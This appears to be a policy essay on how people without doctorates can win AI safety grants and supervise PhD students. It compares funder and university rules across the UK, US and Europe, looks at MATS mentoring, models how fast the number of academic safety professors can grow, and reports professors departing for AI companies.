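Funders who care mainly about AI safety have more reason to accept applicants without a PhD, because many AI safety researchers don't have one. The largest recent test of this in Britain is the Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and charities. It offered between £50,000 and £1 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

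In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI asked applicants for a link to an academic profile or LinkedIn page and for the team's five most relevant pieces of work, which could be patents, preprints or products as well as publications. The application form had no field for a doctorate. Assessors judged whether the team had the expertise, experience and track record to deliver. Asked whether career changers with little research experience could apply, AISI said it would consider each case, but that approval was less likely without evidence that they had done such work successfully.

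AISI was firmer about employment, and required the lead applicant to have a contract with the host organisation for the whole grant. Since PhD students are not usually employees in Britain, most could join a project only as collaborators. If a student's proposal reached the shortlist, AISI would ask the team to name an employed member as lead. The rule therefore allowed an engineer with a contract but no degree to lead a project, while excluding most PhD students, even those with several good papers.

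Independent researchers could also apply, and AISI expected to pair them with an organisation that would receive and manage the grant. AISI did not explain how this fitted with the requirement for an employment contract. Presumably the organisation would have had to employ the researcher, or AISI would have had to make an exception. Pairing researchers with a host was still unusually helpful, because finding a willing one is the hardest part of applying for most people outside universities.

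AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is about 7 per cent of all applications and 59 per cent of those shortlisted. The winning projects came from only eight countries, according to the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). AISI highlighted three projects. Professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford lead two of them, and the third belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Three examples are too few to judge the other 57 by, and AISI has not reported how many project leads lack a doctorate. Without that number, it is unclear whether open rules led to different winners or only to more applications.

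The Alignment Project is now closed. In February 2026 AISI promised a second round that summer, but it now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run further academic grant programmes. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. According to AISI's *Grants*, the fund was for researchers based at universities and nonprofits, so its applicants needed a host too.

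Private donors have more freedom to choose whom they fund. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research and has supported individuals as well as universities and nonprofits. It can fund someone because its staff have read their work and think it is good. Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact and cooperate, also support academic work on safety, and their terms can differ from one call to the next. Schmidt Sciences helped pay for the Alignment Project, in which each funder could score applications by its own criteria.

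If a private grant goes to a university, however, the university's rules on PIs usually apply, as they do to public money. A donor who wants to support a researcher without a doctorate may find it quicker to give the money to a nonprofit. This suits the researcher but does not help build up a university group.

### Who a university accepts as PI

American universities often have a written policy that gives some staff automatic principal investigator status and makes everyone else ask permission. Temple University includes a doctorate among the conditions for automatic status. Brandeis University and the University of Minnesota let other expertise count. The difference matters most to research staff, because professors nearly always qualify under either kind of policy.

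At some universities, the job title matters more than the degree. Stanford generally reserves principal investigator status for its professors, so a research scientist there has to ask for an exception whether or not they have a PhD. A doctorate helps only indirectly, by making them a stronger candidate for a professorship.

To request an exception, the head of department normally writes to a dean or the university's head of research, explaining why the researcher should lead the project and confirming that the department will provide space and support. Sometimes the university also wants a professor to act as co-investigator, or to promise to take over if the researcher leaves. Permission often covers a single project. The researcher has to secure it before the funder's deadline, without knowing whether the proposal will succeed.

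Universities have a practical reason to restrict who can be a PI. A PI can hire people, commit laboratory space and sign up to several years of reports, and if the PI's own contract runs out halfway through, somebody else has to finish the project. A head of department can reasonably worry about a one-year research fellow taking on a three-year grant, but that worry is about the contract and applies equally to a fellow with a doctorate. Requiring a doctorate as well makes sense only if the university thinks it has no other way to judge competence. The funder's reviewers will assess the applicant's competence anyway, so the university could leave much of that judgement to them.

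It is hard to know how often universities refuse exceptions, because a researcher who expects a refusal probably won't ask, and a head of department can turn down an informal request without recording it. A generous exceptions policy may therefore help fewer people than it seems to, especially if research staff have never heard of it.

### Setting up a new organisation instead

A researcher could found a nonprofit and apply for grants through it instead of a university. This often works for private money but would take years for UKRI money. Times Higher Education's *UKRI urged to loosen funding rules for new research bodies* (2026) describes an open letter in which 16 organisations, including the Royal Academy of Engineering, complained that UKRI's rules amount to a ban on new research bodies. A new organisation has to show three years of audited accounts, and research income or spending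 that averages £500,000 a year.

The letter praised UKRI for dropping its requirement that an organisation have a minimum number of staff with PhDs. UKRI also does not require the project lead to have one. The financial test remains, and a small safety nonprofit will struggle to meet it however good its researchers are. UKRI replied that it has to protect taxpayers' money and is considering what more it can do to support different kinds of institution.

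### A £500,000 proposal

Suppose the engineer York could have considered for a lectureship now wants a grant. She has eight years' experience at a frontier lab but no doctorate. She has left the lab, lives in Britain and has no university post. Her two-year alignment project would cost £500,000, including computing and salaries for her and two colleagues.

| Route | Doctorate required? | Where the application stops | Who could let it through |
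|---|---|---|---|
| NSF CAREER award | Yes | At the funder, which would also want a faculty post in the US | Nobody, unless NSF changes the rule |
| ERC Starting Grant | Yes | At the funder, because she has no thesis defence date | Nobody, unless the ERC changes the rule |
| Royal Academy of Engineering fellowship | Yes | At the funder | Nobody, unless the Academy changes the rule |
| EPSRC Open Fellowship | No, four years' experience was enough | The scheme has closed | EPSRC, by reopening it |
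| EPSRC mathematics fellowship | Probably | At the funder, on the stricter reading | EPSRC, by accepting equivalent experience |
| Future Leaders Fellowship | Not in the main rules | At the university's internal selection | The selection panel, and a department willing to promise a post |
| EPSRC new investigator award | No | At the university, because she has no contract | A head of department with money for a salary |
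| Alignment Project | No | The scheme has closed | AISI, by running another round |
| Private grant through a nonprofit | Depends on the donor | At the donor, if its staff are not convinced | The donor's staff |
| A professor's grant | Not for her | She gets the work but is not the PI | The professor |

The new investigator award could suit her because EPSRC does not require a degree, sets no limit on the size of the grant and typically funds projects of one to three years. But she might exceed the limit on supervising postdoctoral staff if she managed researchers with PhDs at the company, so she would need to check how EPSRC counts that. If she were too senior for the award, she could apply for a standard EPSRC grant under UKRI's general policy, where she would compete with established professors.

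The harder problem is her salary. EPSRC expects the project lead to spend only 10 to 20 per cent of their time on a new investigator award, which is between two and a half and five months of work over two years. The university would have to find the rest of her salary elsewhere. It would also have to cover £100,000 of the project's £500,000 full cost, because EPSRC pays only 80 per cent.

She can't avoid this by asking the university to hire her if she wins the grant. UKRI's general policy seems to leave some room for that, since it requires the contract to be in place before the grant starts and does not mention the application date. But for the new investigator award, EPSRC forbids fixed-term appointments that depend on winning the award, and does not count a postdoctoral contract as a substantial relationship with the university. The university must therefore be willing to employ her whether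 or not she wins. A lecturer does not have this problem, because the university already pays them for teaching and other work.

A fellowship would solve the salary problem, since it pays for most or all of the fellow's time, but funders ask for a PhD most often when awarding fellowships. The Future Leaders Fellowship may be an exception. It has funded projects costing from £300,000 to more than £2 million, so £500,000 would be within its range. She would need to turn a two-year project into a programme of at least four years, then persuade a university to give her one of its limited places and, eventually, a permanent job. The latest round closed in June 2026.

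The Alignment Project would have suited her best. In the summer of 2025 she could have applied without a host, using her papers and years at the company as evidence. AISI would have tried to find an organisation to manage the grant, which would have covered all eligible costs, including her full salary. She would still have had to beat most of the other 800 applicants. If she applied for a private grant today, she would also face no degree rules, but she would probably have to find a host herself or work outside a university.

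Founding her own nonprofit would not make her eligible for UKRI's schemes either. Even if a donor gave it the full £500,000, that would average £250,000 a year over the two-year project, half of what UKRI asks for, and the nonprofit would still lack the required three years of accounts.

Her most likely way into a university is to find a professor who will submit the proposal as PI. The university then hires her as research staff on the grant. UKRI would let her be project co-lead on many standard grants if her contract lasts as long as the grant supports her, though EPSRC generally does not allow co-leads on new investigator awards. The professor may let her run the research as she chooses. But when she next applies for a job, the grant will count mainly towards the professor's record, even though she designed it.

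## Who may supervise doctoral students

The professor who submits the engineer's proposal may want to spend part of the grant on a doctoral student. The engineer could choose the student's research problem, meet them every day and teach them most of what they learn, but someone else would probably be the main supervisor. Universities' written rules would usually exclude the engineer from that role because of her job, and only sometimes because she has no doctorate.

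### What a main supervisor does that a mentor cannot

A mentor gives advice that a student can ignore, but a main supervisor also has formal duties, which the University of Cambridge's *Framework for supervisor arrangements* (2023) sets out. The supervisor normally helps to select the student and then checks that the topic can produce an original thesis within the funded period. The supervisor also reports on progress every term, recommends whether the student should continue after the first-year assessment, and nominates the examiners. The supervisor should have the final say on a student's funding only if it comes from the supervisor's own grant, so someone who can't be a PI can't promise a student a funded place.

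Under Cambridge's *Code of Practice for research students starting their course in 2025-26*, a Degree Committee makes the final decisions. It appoints the supervisors and examiners, and acts on the examiners' recommendation about the degree. Supervisors can't examine their own students.

American supervisors have more power. In electrical engineering and computer science at UC Berkeley, the main supervisor decides when the thesis is ready and chairs the committee that judges it, according to the department's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024). Students should find a permanent supervisor by the end of their second semester, and those who never find one can't stay on the programme. The supervisor is also the first person they should ask about money. The MIT/WHOI Joint Program's *AOSE handbook* (2024), for a doctoral programme in ocean engineering, lists securing the student's financial support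 among a supervisor's main responsibilities.

Some of the best-known American universities don't mention supervisors' own degrees in their rules on who may supervise doctoral students, even though a supervisor there helps decide whether their own student gets a doctorate.

### American rules

In UC Berkeley's EECS department, any member who belongs to the Academic Senate can be a main supervisor. The Senate is the body through which University of California faculty help run the university, and it includes assistant professors and teaching professors. The department sets no separate degree requirement, so a professor without a doctorate would qualify. Adjunct professors need an exception, and some affiliated faculty can only co-supervise. The research staff job at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI required a doctorate, but it is not on the list of posts whose holders can supervise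 alone.

MIT leaves more to its departments. MIT's *Thesis* calls supervision by a faculty member, or by a staff member whom the department approves, "a fixed requirement", but does not specify what degree the supervisor must hold. Many departments let senior research scientists and engineers supervise, according to the MIT/WHOI Joint Program. MIT EECS's *Faculty Research Interests Guide 2023* (2022) says that the electrical engineering and computer science department's own faculty supervise most of its theses, but research staff from other departments may also do so.

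Some American universities keep a separate list of people who may supervise doctoral students. Georgia Tech's *Thesis and Dissertation Policy*, for example, requires the main supervisor to belong to its Graduate Thesis Faculty. A researcher without a doctorate has to get onto the list there before any student can choose them.

The University of Oregon is stricter. Its *Dissertation Committee Policy*, in force since July 2026, requires the main supervisor of a PhD to have both a doctorate and a faculty post. The post can be fairly junior, so a career instructor with a doctorate qualifies, though probably would not at Berkeley. A full professor without a doctorate does not qualify, but would at Berkeley.

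Outside experts usually need special permission. Berkeley will consider an off-campus supervisor "of sufficient distinction" if a Senate member co-supervises. Its examples are a Stanford professor and researchers at two nearby research institutes, so an engineer at a company might be harder to get approved. Experts joining only the thesis committee also need approval, and the student has to explain on Berkeley's *EECS Non-Senate Committee Request Form* why nobody on campus could provide the same expertise. A student should be able to make that case fairly easily for someone who has trained frontier models. At Oregon, outsiders can join a committee by petition, but if they have no doctorate or other top degree in their field, the department must make "a compelling argument" that the student needs their knowledge.

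### Oxford and Cambridge

At Cambridge, a main supervisor will "normally" hold a doctorate and have at least a half-time academic or research job at the university. The Degree Committee could presumably approve an experienced researcher without a doctorate, though Cambridge gives no examples of when it should. Cambridge sets no degree requirement for co-supervisors. External co-supervisors must work in a relevant field but don't have to be active researchers.

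In *The supervisory structure and sources of support*, Oxford's MPLS Division, the science division that includes computer science, sets out who may supervise. A main supervisor normally has a permanent contract as an associate professor or above, or as a senior researcher. A researcher whose independent fellowship lasts as long as the student's degree can also qualify. These conditions do not include a doctorate, but co-supervisors from companies normally need "a relevant doctorate" and at least three years in research and development. Oxford's own research staff can co-supervise if they are at grade 8 or above, and the rules do not mention a degree for them.

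The engineer could therefore co-supervise a student if Oxford hired her at grade 8. If she then went back to her old company, she would normally lose her eligibility, although she would know just as much about AI safety. Oxford may trust its hiring process to judge its own staff and want other evidence about people it didn't hire, but published research would be better evidence about an AI safety researcher than a doctorate in a neighbouring subject.

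York St John University, which is separate from the University of York, comes closer to testing the relevant knowledge. Its *Eligibility criteria for research degree supervision and supervisory teams* requires an external co-supervisor to show familiarity with the level and kind of research needed for the degree. The student must also have a main supervisor and a co-supervisor inside the university.

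### France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Germany

In France, a main supervisor is usually a professor or someone with the *habilitation à diriger des recherches*. Researchers normally earn this qualification some years after the doctorate, by writing an account of their research and defending it before a jury. Under the 1988 ministerial order that governs it, candidates need a doctorate, or a diploma, work or experience at an equivalent level. A French university could therefore in principle award the habilitation to someone who never wrote a thesis. It can also approve a main supervisor who has no habilitation, but that person must have a doctorate.

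Co-supervision in France is less formal. Many students work day to day with a researcher who isn't habilitated. Under the national CIFRE scheme, a company employs the doctoral student, and an engineer there can guide the research alongside the university supervisor.

Dutch universities call the main supervisor the *promotor*, and the right to act as one is called the *ius promovendi*. Full professors have this right because of their post. Since 2017, universities have also been able to give it to other staff, such as associate professors, if they hold a doctorate and the university considers them competent. Only a full professor could therefore be a promotor without a doctorate. Universities generally expect formal co-supervisors to have doctorates too.

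Swedish law requires every doctoral student to have at least two supervisors and lets universities decide most of the conditions for supervising. Many universities want the main supervisor, or at least one of the supervisors, to be a docent, a title for researchers who have done substantial further research and teaching since their doctorate. People without a doctorate can therefore almost never fill that role. Universities differ on whether a co-supervisor needs a doctorate.

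German research institutes employ many doctoral students but generally can't award doctorates, so a student at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, which has groups working on AI safety, needs a university faculty to accept the thesis. The faculty's regulations determine who may supervise, usually professors and people with a habilitation. Some faculties also allow leaders of independent junior groups to supervise, such as those funded by the Emmy Noether Programme, a national scheme for researchers with doctorates. A group leader without that right can direct the student's research day to day but needs a professor to take formal responsibility.

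For someone without a doctorate, the rules work out roughly like this:

| Where | What a main supervisor needs | Could they be main supervisor? | Could they co-supervise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley EECS | Academic Senate post | Yes, with the post | Yes, by special request |
| MIT | Faculty post, or the department's approval | Yes, with either | Up to the department |
| University of Oregon | Doctorate and faculty post | No | No, but they can petition to join the committee |
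| Oxford, sciences | Permanent senior post or long fellowship | Yes, with the post | Yes as senior research staff, normally not from a company |
| Cambridge | Normally a doctorate and at least a half-time post | Only as an exception | Yes |
| France | Usually a professorship or habilitation | Only with one of these | Yes, often informally |
| Netherlands | Full professorship, or another post and a doctorate | Only as a full professor | Usually only as an informal adviser |
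| Sweden | Depends on the university, often docent | Rarely | Depends on the university |
| Germany | Usually a professorship or habilitation | Rarely | Usually only as an informal adviser |

Berkeley and Oxford allow researchers without a doctorate to be main supervisors, but a researcher must first get a qualifying post, and departments usually want a doctorate for that.

### How MATS chooses and uses mentors

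MATS lets people without doctorates do much of what a main supervisor does. Mentors rank the applicants they want to work with, and MATS matches these rankings with the applicants' own. The mentor and fellow then usually choose a project together, though some mentors assign one. MATS pays for the fellows and their computing, so a mentor doesn't need a grant.

MATS has had to turn mentors away. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take only 80. Filan's *MATS mentor selection* describes how MATS chose among them. Applicants described their field, their research and mentoring experience, and possible projects. Twelve advisers from nonprofits, company safety teams, think tanks and grant-makers then rated them, with a median of four reviews per applicant. MATS generally accepted people who averaged at least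 7 out of 10, and took some who scored between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from past fellows to decide how many new fellows each should get.

One reader objected that outsiders could not check the judgement of MATS's anonymous advisers. MATS had offered them anonymity so that they would be frank, and it later named some of them. A small community could still keep choosing mentors who share its views. A university's rule about rank is cruder, but anyone can check whether a supervisor meets it. MATS, however, considers how well a mentor has mentored, which neither a doctorate nor a professorship can show.

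Some MATS mentors have no doctorate. MATS lists Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research and whose profile there mentions no degree higher than a bachelor's in computer science. Neel Nanda, who has no graduate degree either, has worked with about 60 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. If each stayed for twelve weeks, they did about fourteen years of full-time research in total, roughly as much as four British doctorates, and extensions would add to that. Nanda has therefore probably overseen about as much trainee research as a professor who has graduated several students, but spread across many more people.

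People can also become mentors sooner outside universities. Joseph Bloom, who has a double degree in computational biology and statistics, was one of Nanda's fellows. He has since mentored on LASR, a research programme in London, and now heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. A university would normally have expected him to finish a doctorate before supervising anyone.

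### What MATS fellows do not get

MATS has trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021. Its summer 2026 programme was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) announced that MATS has moved to three programmes a year. Three-quarters of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. MATS is very selective, so many of them might have found such jobs anyway.

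MATS fellows get closer supervision than many doctoral students. They have at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet a research manager every week. Oxford's science students can typically expect to meet a supervisor, or another member of the supervisory team, once every two weeks. But the main MATS programme lasts only ten to twelve weeks. Fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months, and about 80 per cent of recent applicants got one. Even with the longest extension, a fellow has little more than a year to find a research problem and try another if the first fails.

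MATS fellows do not get a degree, and no outside examiner has to accept their work. They present their research at a symposium and can submit papers to conferences. MATS is independent of UC Berkeley, although many fellows work in the city, and it does not give them student cards. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the biggest remaining obstacles to an AI safety career that fellows from that programme reported were publication record and funding. A doctorate would have given them several years to build a publication record, and usually a stipend.

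A fellow who later decides to take a doctorate may have to start again. MIT gives no thesis credit for work from before the student registered, so a good MATS paper would help with admission but could not become a thesis chapter. Some fellows go on to universities. Johannes Treutlein took part in MATS in 2022, then started a doctorate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. For people like him, MATS takes the place of the research assistant job that many applicants take before a doctorate.

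### What the supervision rules protect

A doctoral student is in a weak position if a supervisor leaves, loses interest or runs out of money. The University of Cambridge's *Supervisor appointment* gives accountability and the student's experience as the principles for choosing supervisors, and states that a supervisor's job should normally last at least as long as the shortest version of the course. Oxford's MPLS Division won't appoint a main supervisor who it knows will leave before the student is due to finish. The risk of a supervisor leaving justifies requiring a long contract but not a doctorate, as does a university's worry about who can be a PI.

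Accountability also depends more on employment than on degrees. Cambridge's Degree Committee monitors supervisors, makes sure they attend training and finds a replacement if one becomes unavailable. It would have trouble doing this with someone at a company in another country, who has no obligations to the university and might have to stop supervising after changing jobs.

The best argument for requiring the doctorate itself, which departments can also make when hiring, is that a supervisor should know from experience how a thesis can go wrong. But universities don't treat having written a thesis as enough preparation. Oxford gives every first-time supervisor an experienced co-supervisor. At Cambridge, the internal supervisors should normally have, between them, seen at least one doctoral student through to the degree. If these arrangements are good enough for a new lecturer, they should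 also do much to prepare an experienced mentor without a doctorate.

Examination standards are a weaker argument, at least in Britain, because the examiners protect them. The University of York's *Policy on the appointment of PGR examiners* (2025) requires examiners to be independent and impartial, and Cambridge bars supervisors from examining their own students. A poor supervisor might waste years of a student's life but would struggle to get a bad thesis passed. In the United States, where the supervisor often chairs the committee, a university has more reason to care about the supervisor's academic standing. But it could also ask someone else to chair, as Oregon does in biology, chemistry, physics and two other subjects.

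Some of the people the rules exclude have not shown that they can supervise a doctorate. Helping a talented fellow through a twelve-week project is easier in some ways than keeping a doctoral student going for four years, especially when the mentor supplies the idea. Nanda's record shows that he can train researchers, but not that his fellows would have finished theses. Still, it is far more evidence about supervision than can be offered by most new assistant professors, who can take doctoral students straight away.

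### How far co-supervision helps

For the student, co-supervision solves most of this. A professor provides continuity, funding and knowledge of the degree, while a mentor from a lab or nonprofit provides recent experience of AI safety research. Universities already run such arrangements. The University of Leeds' *Eligibility for Research Degree Supervision policy* (2024) treats joint supervision as the norm. Cambridge can add or remove co-supervisors as the project changes, so a busy researcher could join for the year when the student most needs help.

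A co-supervisor who works for an AI company may have a conflict of interest, for example if the student wants to publish evidence that the company's model is unsafe. Cambridge's committee won't appoint a supervisor if it thinks a conflict is likely, so it would be sensible to ask about this before the student chooses a topic. A mentor at a nonprofit with no stake in the model would be a safer choice, but might know less about how it works.

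The arrangement is less satisfactory for the mentor. The professor can decline a student the mentor wants, or steer the thesis towards the professor's own grant. The mentor may also get little credit. Oxford tells departments to record research staff formally as supervisors, because the experience counts when staff apply for fellowships, but an informal mentor has no such record.

Co-supervision also does not necessarily let a group take more students. Cambridge limits the number of students for whom someone can be the main supervisor. If a professor has reached that limit, adding the engineer as co-supervisor does not create another place, even if she would do most of the supervising. She would have to become a main supervisor herself. Oxford could allow that under its existing rules by giving her a permanent post as a senior researcher, but most research staff are on fixed-term contracts.

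## How fast academic AI safety can grow when professors need doctorates

New professors normally have doctorates, which they normally earn under other professors, so the main candidates to become safety professors are the students of current ones. Each generation takes seven or eight years to train, so the number of safety professors can only grow slowly unless people come in from elsewhere.

### How many successors a professor trains

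In epidemiology, the basic reproductive number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects. *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue, 2013) applies the idea to universities, where R0 is the average number of new PhDs one professor trains over a career. In American engineering it was 7.8. If the number of posts stays the same, only one of those 7.8 graduates can replace the professor, so about 12.8 per cent of graduates can get an academic post in the United States.

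In *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024) repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021. They divided each year's PhD graduates by the number of tenured and tenure-track professors, then multiplied by 20, the number of years they assumed a career lasts. The average R0 was 8.1, which gives a graduate about a one in eight chance of a tenure-track position. The chance fell from 18.5 per cent in 2006 to 10.9 per cent in 2014 and then levelled off. In computer science it was about 12 per cent at the end of the period.

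These odds were calculated without tracking what happened to individual graduates. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tracks careers by matching about 150,000 people who had published computer science conference papers with their online career profiles. Of those who finished a PhD in 2020, 15 per cent were in tenure-track posts three years later, down from 26 per cent of those who finished in 2005. The 15 per cent figure is close to Roy's, although the sample is global and excludes graduates who never published at a major conference.

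A commentary in Discover objected that Larson and colleagues had treated every graduate as a would-be professor, although many choose to leave research. An R0 of 8 therefore doesn't mean that seven graduates in eight are disappointed. But even if only half of them want to be professors, about four candidates with doctorates compete for each vacancy. The doctorate requirement is very unlikely to limit the number of professors in computing as a whole. AI safety might be different, because it is a small field that many people want to expand quickly.

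### A growth rate for safety professors

The same reasoning gives a rough growth rate for safety faculty. Suppose each professor has *k* doctoral students at a time and each student takes *T* years to graduate, so a professor produces *k/T* graduates a year. A share *s* of the graduates become safety professors after *p* years as postdocs. Each year a share *d* of professors retire, change subject or leave for a company.

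The people who become professors this year started their doctorates *T* + *p* years ago, when a growing field had fewer professors to take them. If the number of professors grows at a steady rate *r*, the field was smaller at that time by a factor of e^(−r(T + p)). New appointments have to cover both the departures and the growth, so:

r + d = s × (k/T) × e^(−r(T + p))

A computer or a few minutes of trial and error will find *r*, which has no simple formula. In the starting case, each professor has five students, the degree takes 5.5 years and the postdoc two, a tenth of graduates become safety professors, and 5 per cent of professors leave each year. The field then grows by about 2.5 per cent a year. The other rows each change one assumption.

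| Assumption changed | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting case) | 2.5% | 27 |
| A fifth of graduates become safety professors | 6.3% | 11 |
| 10 per cent of professors leave each year | −0.5% | Never |
| Four students per professor | 1.5% | 46 |
| No postdoc | 2.8% | 25 |
| Degree takes 3.5 years, as in Britain | 5.5% | 13 |
| 0.4 graduates per professor a year, the US average | −0.8% | Never |

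Skipping the postdoc does little for growth, because it makes each appointment earlier without increasing the number of people appointed. Shortening the doctorate helps much more, mainly because a professor who always has five students then graduates more of them each year. Universities might not appoint the extra graduates, however.

The last row uses Roy and colleagues' data. An R0 of 8 over a 20-year career means about 0.4 graduates a year, less than half the 0.9 in the starting case. Their average includes professors who have stopped taking students, and safety professors in leading departments probably have larger groups. Still, at the average rate, the field would need to place one graduate in eight as a professor to avoid shrinking. This is the same threshold as before, because the field grows only if *s* is greater than 1/R0.

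The starting case also assumes, optimistically, that a tenth of safety PhD students become safety professors. If only about 15 per cent of computer science PhDs reach the tenure track within three years, most of the safety students who get there would have to stay in safety. For a fifth to become safety professors, safety students would have to reach the tenure track more often than the average graduate, even if none of them changed subject. Students from famous groups might manage that, since American universities hire most of their professors from a small number of institutions.

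The weakest assumption is that *s* stays constant as the field grows. Departments do not create lectureships just because safety groups produce more good graduates, and if the number of posts is fixed, taking more students lowers the share who get one. The equation is therefore best read as an estimate of how quickly the supply of candidates could let the field grow if universities were willing to pay for more posts.

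### Professors who change subject

A field can also grow by attracting people who are already professors. Stuart Russell had taught at Berkeley for three decades before he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Yoshua Bengio was one of the most cited computer scientists in the world when he turned to safety in 2023. Both could already supervise students and didn't need another degree or a new faculty job.

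A small field grows much faster if a few established professors switch into it each year. If a field of 100 safety professors grew as in the starting case, it would have about 129 after ten years and would double in 27. If five established professors also switched to safety each year, it would have about 169 after ten years and would double in 14. Almost all of the extra 40 would be professors who switched. Only about one would be a former student of theirs, because ten years is barely enough time for a student to finish training and be appointed.

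A professor who changes subject usually has grants to finish and students with half-written theses, so the first year or two may produce only a reading group and a workshop paper. Some will never give safety more than part of their time, and others will relabel their existing work on robustness or privacy as safety. But academics seem interested, judging by the response to the Alignment Project, and such a grant could get an established professor to start moving into safety within months.

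The doctorate requirement has not stopped academic AI safety from growing, probably mainly because existing professors can switch to the field. Machine learning, mathematics and philosophy departments contain thousands of professors who already meet the requirement. But recruiting them favours research that resembles their earlier work, and it does little for subjects that people mostly learn inside frontier labs, such as how to train and monitor the largest models.

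### How many researchers leave for companies

The best data on departures come from Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. They linked published papers to US Census Bureau employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. Employment records still cover researchers who join a company and stop publishing. Earlier studies tended to miss these people because they mostly tracked researchers through their publications.

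During the 2010s and into the early 2020s, the share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4 per cent in 2010 to 6.6 per cent in 2021. About 70 per cent of those who left remained in industry over the next five years.

Akcigit and colleagues' departure rates cover everyone who had published a paper and whose main job was at a university, including many doctoral students and postdocs. A student who graduates and joins Google therefore counts as leaving academia, although no department has lost a professor. The rate for professors was probably lower, but the data stop in 2021, before ChatGPT and the hiring that followed it.

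Even a small increase in the rate at which professors leave matters in a field that grows by 2.5 per cent a year. If the departure rate for safety professors rose by 1.2 percentage points, as it did for AI academics in general, the doubling time in the starting case would increase from 27 years to 39.

The same records show that pay has diverged. In 2001 an AI researcher in the top 1 per cent of earners made about $595,000 a year in industry and $301,000 in a university, in 2015 dollars. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, and the difference had grown fivefold to about $1.5 million. These figures exclude shares and options that researchers had not yet cashed in. Most researchers in both sectors earn far less. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to companies with similar academics who moved between universities, and found that those who joined companies ended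 up earning 63 per cent more relative to those who stayed in universities.

Averages may also understate the loss. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. They would otherwise have had the largest research groups and the longest academic careers ahead of them.

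### Losing students before they become professors

Much of the competition happens before anyone applies for a faculty post. Miserocchi and colleagues studied 18,000 researchers who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Decisions on middling papers are partly luck. In 2014, another top conference had two sets of reviewers judge the same papers, and the second set rejected about 60 per cent of those the first had accepted.

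The economists could therefore compare accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories. Among people who did not yet work for Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM, having a paper accepted raised the chance of working for one of these companies by about 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Acceptance moved men towards the companies but not tenure-track jobs, and women towards tenure-track jobs but not the companies.

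The comparison would be misleading if the editors had noticed something promising in the accepted papers that the scores and job histories did not capture. But the result is plausible, and it is awkward for universities because the top-conference paper a student needs to become a professor also attracts recruiters from Google. The six companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, so the study probably leaves out some of the moves that matter most for safety.

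Supervisors have started to consider this when they admit students. The Information's *AI Talent Frenzy Complicates How Universities Retain, Recruit Doctoral Students* describes Naomi Saphra, a language researcher who was about to become an assistant professor at Boston University. She planned to weigh applicants' qualifications against the chance that they would soon leave for a company. A professor with only two or three funded places has good reason to do this, because a student who leaves after two years has used money and time that could have produced a graduate. But that chance is hard to judge from an application, and someone who has already worked at a lab might seem likely to leave when they have in fact decided they prefer universities.

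*AI: The Commercial vs Academia war for AI Researchers*, by Parekh, quotes a press report that computer science students at Harvard get $4,205 a month, or about $50,000 a year. The same report puts potential starting pay at companies at $1 million or more, which can only apply to a few of the most sought-after students. An ordinary engineering salary would still be several times the stipend.

Public funding has been unreliable too. NSF offered about 1,500 graduate research fellowships across all the sciences in 2025, down from just over 2,000 the year before. These fellowships pay the student directly, so a professor can take on a fellow without finding a stipend from a grant. In the starting case, having four students instead of five adds nearly 20 years to the doubling time. In computer science, companies and donors can make up some of the difference, but a new professor who has not yet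 won any grants will find it harder to raise that money than a famous one will.

### The professors who left in 2026

Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Of these professors, 149 went to companies and 62 left to found start-ups. That is about 14 departures a year across all of AI.

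Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says departures of professors to AI companies rose sharply in 2026. *Top American professors leave in batches to join OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI giants* (Zhang, 2026, in Chinese) summarises a list of departures compiled by The Information. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, both known for research on trustworthy AI, joined Meta in July. The physicist Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic the same month. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had joined Google DeepMind in March.

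Companies are also recruiting professors from other subjects. Google and Anthropic have hired three prominent economists since May, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia, according to *AI poaching*, a Washington Post story reprinted by Jewish World Review. The story also covers Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who joined OpenAI's safety division. An established professor like him could have added a safety group to a university at once by changing subject and staying in academia.

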